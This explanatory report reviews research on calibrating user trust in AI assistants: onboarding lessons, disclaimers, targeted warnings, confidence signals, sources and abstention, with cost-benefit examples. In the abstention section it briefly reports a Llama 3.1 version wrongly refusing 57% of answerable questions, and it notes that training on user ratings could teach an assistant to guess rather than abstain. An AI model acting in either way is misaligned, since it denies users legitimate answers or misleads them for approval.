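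The trial shows that a brief lesson can make people more selective about what they plan to ask ChatGPT, at least for a few minutes. The images included examples of questions to try and to avoid, so the trial partly tested whether people had absorbed categories they had just seen. The researchers measured intentions straight after the lesson, and people often don't do what they intend. They also made participants stay on the page, which social media can't do. The trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers to the higher-risk questions were worse, or whether participants would recognize a bad answer.

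The other trial tested how people with much more training respond to wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan to measure automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, among physicians using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

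About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the physicians with flawed advice got about 62% of the other three right. That would mean they resisted or never saw many of the errors, but the errors lowered their accuracy considerably.

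Since both groups had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. The comparison also mixes two effects, because the physicians who received an error also missed out on sound advice. A group without ChatGPT would have separated the two. The trial does show that 20 hours of general training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice.

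*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a related trial of 58 physicians, also trained and also in Pakistan. Those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%, which suggests that losing sound advice can make diagnostic reasoning much worse. The LLM on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it, so these physicians apparently rejected or overlooked some good advice. This trial had no untrained group either. Together, the two trials suggest that trained physicians can follow an LLM too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right, and that a general instruction to be more critical addresses only the first problem.

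None of these trials compared a general lesson with a lesson on specific failure patterns. The health-literacy lesson comes closest to combining the two, since it named kinds of question that people could recognize before asking. A team without confirmed regions could reasonably start with a lesson like that and add specific patterns as it confirms them.

### How many patterns to teach and how to word them

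Neither onboarding study varied the number of patterns, so we can't tell from them how many is best. Mozannar and colleagues used ten regions for traffic lights and seven for exam questions. Stringham and colleagues point out that five patterns burden users more than one does. Each extra rule also gives people another chance to apply it to the wrong question, as happened with moral scenarios.

A team can choose which patterns to teach by ranking the confirmed regions by expected harm and stopping when the next one adds little. Suppose five regions account for 35%, 20%, 8%, 3% and 2% of the expected harm. The first two cover 55% of it, and the last two together add only 5%. Two or three patterns seem a sensible starting point for the general public, though this is a judgement the team should test. People who use an assistant every day for one kind of work could probably learn more. The system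 can still warn users about the remaining regions when an answer appears.

The wording has to let users recognize the situation from what they already know. Mozannar and colleagues recommend limiting LLM-written descriptions to 20 words. These invented examples keep to that limit, avoid vague words such as "complex", and add some precautions that the experiments suggest.

| Draft | Problem | Better wording |
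|---|---|---|
| The assistant struggles with complex trips | Users can't tell which trips count as complex | If you say how long a climb will take, the assistant often accepts your figure. Ask the rangers. |
| The assistant is often wrong about opening hours | "Often" could mean almost anything | The assistant got 3 in 10 opening hours wrong. Check the place's own website. |
| Don't trust the assistant on medicines | It frightens people away from right answers and offers no alternative | Before you combine two medicines, ask a pharmacist, even if the assistant says it's safe. |
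| The assistant is good at health questions | It invites trust in areas the team hasn't tested | The assistant explains medical terms well. This doesn't apply to interpreting your own test results. |

Descriptions of strengths need particular care, because a user who assumes a strength extends further than it does will trust wrong answers. But leaving strengths out altogether may teach people to avoid the assistant even where it would help them. The safest approach is to mention only strengths that the team has tested as thoroughly as the weaknesses, and to state the limits of each.

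Each lesson should also include a near miss, a question that looks as if it fits the pattern but doesn't. For the rule about climbing times, the near miss could be a question about how long the climb takes that doesn't suggest a figure. The learner answers first and then learns why the rule doesn't apply. The lesson should also include some cases that fit the pattern but that the assistant gets right. Otherwise people may conclude that the assistant is always wrong in such cases and stop believing the rule the first time it gets one right.

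Before using the lesson widely, the team should test it on people like its users, with new questions. About half should fit the patterns and half should be near misses. If people flag the questions that fit but also many of the near misses, the description is too broad. A second test a week or two later shows what they remember. The lesson should include the assistant's version and the date, and when a region expires, the team has to tell the people who learned the old rule. Otherwise they may keep avoiding an assistant that has become reliable on that subject, or trusting a strength it no longer has.

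## Warning users when a doubtful answer appears

Users who have learned two or three failure patterns still have to remember them at the right moment, and they haven't learned about the assistant's other weak spots. A notice beside the answer avoids both problems. It can be a general disclaimer shown with every answer, or a targeted warning shown only when the system predicts, based on the question or the answer, that the answer is likely to be wrong.

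### What general disclaimers do

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the disclaimer and in 15.9% with it.

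The trial doesn't show that such warnings fail with people who trust the assistant. The students gave the advice only about half as much weight as people did in earlier research, so the disclaimer had little reliance to reduce. The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who changed their mind wasn't clearly making a mistake. The result is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which means the true rate with the disclaimer could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 32%.

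Other medical students have been less sceptical. In a trial with 111 novices, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

A disclaimer did seem to help in an experiment where people relied more on the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 online workers to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had arranged for much of the advice to be wrong. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.

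On the logic questions, people without the reminder followed wrong advice 56% of the time when it differed from their own answer. People with the reminder followed it 44% of the time, and they also refused right advice slightly less often (29% versus 34%). The ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed improved significantly (p = 0.04), but that was one of many comparisons, and the ratio didn't improve significantly on the jars. Participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

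*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to how people treat wrong answers from chatbots that a company, hospital or employer provides. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that more specific information about where an AI fails looks promising but has had little testing. The paper reports no new experiment and doesn't pool the results. Only three of the 18 studies tested a general disclaimer, and two of those are the experiments described above, so "mixed" is fair but "weakest" is less certain.

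According to the review, nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted or checked it. If a disclaimer made people suspicious without helping them find the error, most of the studies would show only that it had failed.

In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study from August 2026, Todkar asked 52 people to rate short advisory paragraphs about finance, health and AI. The disclaimer was missing, in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Its position had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.23 to 3.40 given by the other groups, so the question evidently didn't measure what it was meant to. Todkar also suggests that a disclaimer can increase trust by making an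 AI seem honest about its limits. This is plausible, but it rests on a few written comments.

Disclaimers have almost disappeared from language models' answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of answers in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher whom O'Donnell quotes in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, thinks dropping them may be a way to win users' trust and increase use.

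A disclaimer doesn't necessarily protect a company either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Three triggers for a targeted warning

A targeted warning needs a trigger, a rule for when to show it. Two numbers describe its accuracy: the share of wrong answers it catches and the share of right answers it flags by mistake. Neither number carries over well from one assistant or subject to another, so a team has to measure both on its own graded answers.

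**The question matches a known region.** A program compares each question with the descriptions of confirmed regions and shows a warning if one fits. If the program makes no matching mistakes, the warning is as accurate as the description. In the earlier invented example, pattern A would catch 15% of the errors and flag about 4% of the right answers, while pattern B would catch 75% of the errors but flag 44% of the right answers.

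This trigger doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence, so it can catch errors that the assistant states with complete certainty. It misses every error outside the known regions, and it keeps flagging good answers in regions that are no longer error-prone.

**The assistant is unsure.** A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that it writes, and a program can flag answers in which these are low. But a model may hesitate between "start early" and "set off early" while being sure of the advice. A better method is to ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. The spread of the answers is

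entropy = − sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × log of that share)

If ten answers to a question about a climb split five, three and two between three different times, the entropy is 1.03 (using natural logarithms). If all ten give the same time, the entropy is zero. The drawback is that the assistant has to answer every question several times.

When all questions were included, as they would be for a live assistant, confidence was only a weak guide to which answers an update had broken in Sheng and Lu's tests of small open models.

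Neither word probabilities nor repeated answers can reveal an error that the assistant makes confidently every time. An assistant that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers. If a user says that Mount Shasta takes eight hours and the assistant accepts this, it may write ten packing lists that all assume eight hours. Users are also least likely to discover these errors by asking again.

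**A separate model predicts failure.** A team can train a second model on graded answers, or prompt an existing one, to judge whether a new answer is wrong. This model can check the whole conversation for signs of trouble, such as the assistant never questioning a figure. The ImpactBench judge's fairly high agreement with experts doesn't show how accurately it would trigger warnings. Most answers in ordinary use are right, so a judge that marked every answer acceptable could agree with experts even more often without catching a single error.

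The second model misses failures unlike those in its training data, as well as faults that the graders overlooked. If it learned from much the same texts as the assistant, it may also have the same misconceptions. Letting it search for sources reduces this risk but makes it slower.

Combining triggers helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose one catches 40% of wrong answers and flags 4% of right ones, and another catches 50% and flags 6%. If they work independently, a system that warns when either fires catches 70% of wrong answers and flags just under 10% of right ones. If both depend on the assistant's confidence, they will miss many of the same confident errors and catch fewer than 70%. A confidence trigger therefore pairs well with one that fires on the kinds of questions the assistant is known to get wrong, since that trigger doesn't depend on confidence.

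### How many warnings are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms when the assistant is usually right. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a trigger that catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the right ones produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
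| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or 30%, appear on answers that are actually wrong. A notice reading "This answer is wrong" would therefore be false more than twice as often as true, while "About 3 in 10 answers like this are wrong" would be accurate. Answers without a warning are wrong 1.2% of the time, well below the overall 5%, but users may take the absence of a warning as a guarantee. If the assistant's doubts trigger the warnings, the ten errors without one will also tend to be those the assistant states confidently.

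As the assistant improves, a larger share of the warnings are false alarms. If 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same trigger raises 107 warnings, only eight of them for wrong answers. To keep its warnings credible, the team would have to make the trigger stricter with each improvement, even though it would then catch fewer errors.

These rates are also optimistic. If the trigger's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of wrong answers while flagging 10% of right ones requires an AUC of about 0.93. Sheng and Lu found an AUC of 0.59 to 0.63 for confidence on all questions. At that level, a trigger that flags 10% of right answers would catch only about a fifth of the wrong ones, and only about ten of its roughly 105 warnings would be for wrong answers.

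### When a warning is worth its cost

Whether 95 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost and what the 40 deserved warnings prevent. The earlier formula for expected harm needs one more factor, the share of followers that the warning stops. A warning is worth showing when

chance of error × chance of following × share of followers it stops × harm > cost of the warning

Dividing by everything except the chance of error gives the threshold:

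chance of error > cost ÷ (chance of following × share of followers it stops × harm)

In the earlier invented figures for combining medicines, users follow 70% of wrong answers and each followed error does 200 units of harm. Suppose a warning stops 30% of those followers and costs 2 units in time and irritation. The threshold is

2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 × 200) = 4.8%

so the system should warn when the chance of error is above about 5%. If the harm is only 5, the same calculation gives 190%. The chance of error can't exceed 100%, so the warning is never worth showing, even when the answer is certainly wrong. With these figures, the harm has to be at least 9.5 before any warning pays.

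The rule also shows why a targeted warning can be better than a general disclaimer. Suppose all 1,000 answers in the table concern medicines. Showing the warning with every answer would prevent 2,100 units of harm but impose a burden of 2,000 units, so the benefit would barely exceed the burden. Showing it with only the 135 flagged answers would prevent 1,680 units of harm and impose a burden of 270.

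The least certain input is the share of people who would follow a wrong answer but are stopped by the warning. In the logic task that Bo and colleagues used, the disclaimer reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 56% to 44%, so it stopped about 21% of those who would otherwise have followed it. At that rate, the threshold for medicines is about 7%. If users get so used to the warning that it stops only 10% of those who would follow a wrong answer, the threshold is 14%. A team can measure this share by withholding the warning from a random group of test users and comparing how many people in each group follow the same wrong answers.

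Some users are also more likely than others to follow an answer. In the trip task that Liu and colleagues set, people with high overreliance often copied whole paragraphs unchanged, and someone who does this may be about to act on the text. If the chance that such a user follows the answer is 90% rather than 70%, the threshold falls to 3.7%. A system could save some of its warnings until a user copies the text, although one small study doesn't establish that copying means trust.

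So far, the cost has covered only the interruption. A warning can also make someone reject a right answer, and that can be serious if they then stop taking a medicine they need. Suppose the warning leads users to drop 10% of right answers and each loss costs 100. The warning then pays when

chance of error × 42 > 2 + (1 − chance of error) × 10

where 42 is 0.7 × 0.3 × 200. The threshold rises from 5% to 23%. A team that ignores rejected right answers could therefore warn far too often, especially in the subjects where it most wants to be careful.

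### Telling users that the assistant is unsure

The simplest targeted warning is to show the user the assistant's doubt, in words ("I'm not sure"), as a percentage, or with a label such as "low confidence". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a simple physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Half the answers were meant to be wrong. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, recommended a starting dose five times too high.

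On average, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 when they came with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when they came with a low-confidence one. The low-confidence signal didn't lower ratings detectably more for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers assigned the signals without regard to correctness, so this is roughly what we would expect if people had no other way to judge the answers. The small size of the drop is more worrying, because it suggests that even an accurate confidence signal wouldn't change many minds, although people who had to act on an answer might take the signal more seriously than people rating a screenshot.

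The researchers also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer and that she wouldn't need to. A notice such as "3 in 10 answers like this were wrong when we tested them" is harder to misread, provided the team has test results to support it.

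Bo and colleagues measured how people behaved when given the disclaimer, pink and red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, or a version of the advice that gave the reasoning but left out the final answer. The table includes only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jar estimates, advice counts as wrong if following it wouldn't have improved the estimate, and people count as following it if their estimate moved more than halfway towards it.

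| Shown to the user | Logic: followed wrong advice | Logic: refused right advice | Jars: followed wrong advice | Jars: refused right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| General disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer both clearly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people reject more right advice, but those increases weren't statistically significant. If the figures for highlighting are accurate and both kinds of mistake matter equally, highlighting reduces total mistakes only when more than 44% of the advice is wrong. For most assistants, highlighting would therefore be useful only in the areas where they are wrong most often, or on subjects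 where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

People who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence on the logic questions when they had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one. This may be because word probabilities are a poor guide to which claims are doubtful, so a reader can check every red word and still miss the flaw in the argument.

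### Giving a reason or a source

A warning that gives a specific reason tells the user what to check. In a plan for Mount Shasta, "This answer may be inaccurate" could apply to any sentence, but "The assistant accepted your estimate of eight hours without checking it" identifies one figure, which the user can compare with the rangers' advice.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) presents a system that picks out the doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them, and gives users context for judging each one and options for what to do next. In a study, 18 people used both U-Lens and a system that showed only confidence cues. They checked answers more efficiently with U-Lens and reported a lower workload. The study was small, but its results are a good reason to test the design further, particularly to find out whether users follow fewer wrong answers.

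Blanchard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing where an AI tends to fail improved how well people detected its errors and relied on it in three tasks. But a reason has to be right to be useful, and the vague recommendations that Mozannar and colleagues displayed beside exam questions seem, if anything, to have lowered accuracy.

Sources let users check a claim. According to Blanchard and colleagues, an experiment by Kim and colleagues found that users relied less on wrong answers when answers came with sources, but explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. A fluent explanation of why to trust a doubtful answer may therefore harm users who need a reason to doubt it.

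But sources only help if people read and understand them. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that reviewing an assistant's sources was one of the most common ways to check its answers. Some interviewees said that opening the links could feel like too much effort. They liked the idea of seeing the relevant passage next to the answer, which would also help reveal when a source doesn't support the claim.

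Reading more does not guarantee that users will judge an answer correctly either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

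The group with suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly, the other group 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen or reworded the questions so that a simple search wouldn't give the answer. A shop's opening hours are much easier to look up, so "check the website" may work well for them but poorly for a question about contract law. A team should test whether its users can complete the check that a warning recommends.

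### Arguing both sides or asking for a guess first

An assistant can also present a case against its own answer. In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on similar subjects. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

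People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. That would make two-sided arguments unusually attractive, since most other measures also reduce reliance on good advice.

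Caution is warranted because the comparison on wrong answers was exploratory and each person saw only one such question. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. The later conference paper *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) treats the experiment as preliminary and describes its result as a failure to find benefits.

Across both groups, people ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had first got wrong. They sided with its error on the rest, which was more than 60%. In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer when asked again. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. This is some evidence that repeated questioning can expose errors, but questioning won't help with an assistant that gives the same wrong answer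 every time.

Presenting arguments for each side suits questions with two or three serious options, such as whether to repay a loan early, but not simple factual questions, such as when a shop opens. If the assistant argues as strongly for a dangerous option as for a safe one, it could create the false balance that graders mark as a fault.

A required first guess makes the user commit to an answer before seeing the assistant's. It is one of several designs, called cognitive forcing functions, that make people think before they accept a suggestion. In work on nutrition decisions included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs can reduce overreliance. The experiments by Kıyak, Bo and Recchia and their colleagues did not measure the effect of guessing first, because every participant had to guess.

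A user's first guess is most useful when the user knows something about the subject. Suppose a user and an assistant are each right on 75% of two-choice questions, and their errors are independent. The assistant is right 90% of the time when they agree but only half the time when they disagree, so a disagreement is a good reason to show a warning. If the user is right only 55% of the time, which was roughly people's accuracy before they consulted GPT-3.5, the assistant is right 79% of the time when they agree and 71% when they disagree, so the guess takes the user time and reveals very little about whether the assistant is right.

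### Referring the user elsewhere or giving no answer

A referral sends the user to someone who can answer the question, such as a pharmacist or a ranger. It is easy to add, but users can easily ignore it. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the labetalol answers, including the one with the excessive dose, came with advice to consult a healthcare professional. People still rated the accuracy of the medical answers at about 3.6 out of 5. The referral clearly didn't make people reject the answers, but the experiment can't show what difference it made because every version included one.

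A referral probably works better if it includes what to ask and why: "Ask a pharmacist whether these two medicines interact. The assistant has missed interactions like this." It also has to be practical. Suppose a referral stops 60% of followers and burdens the user by 10 units, while an ordinary warning stops 30% and burdens the user by 2. With the medicine figures, and ignoring right answers that users reject, the referral is better once the chance of error exceeds about 19%. The burden may be far higher for someone who can't reach a pharmacist until Monday, and the referral should include what is safe to do in the meantime.

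Abstention, or giving no answer, stops every user from following a wrong answer, but it also withholds right ones. In the example with 135 flagged answers, abstaining instead of warning would block 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Some models abstain too readily. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest fabrication rate when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered.

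Users don't like it when a system refuses to answer, either. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate 18 responses each from a system that never refused, refused occasionally, or refused often. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with fabricated ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the fabricated answers less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for the refusal, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. Refusing some questions didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate.

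Participants rated answers to general questions they hadn't asked, and someone planning a climb might well prefer no answer to a wrong one. The study also measured satisfaction, which is a poor guide to what protects people. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings could teach it to guess when it should abstain.

The cost of losing a right answer largely determines when abstention makes sense. With the medicine figures used above, including a loss of 100 for each right answer that a user doesn't get to use, the best choice changes with the chance of error:

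| Chance of error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 23% | Answer without a warning |
| 23% to 47% | Answer with a warning |
| Above 47% | Don't answer |

The average flagged answer in the earlier example, with a 30% chance of error, would get a warning. If users could easily get the right answer elsewhere, losing it would harm them less, and abstention would make sense at a lower chance of error. A referral can reduce that harm, so it works well with abstention.

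An assistant can also answer part of a question and abstain from the rest. For a question about climbing Mount Shasta, it could provide the packing list, explain that the list depends on how long the climb takes, and refer the user to the rangers for that figure. The user then gets most of the useful answer and knows what they still need to find out.
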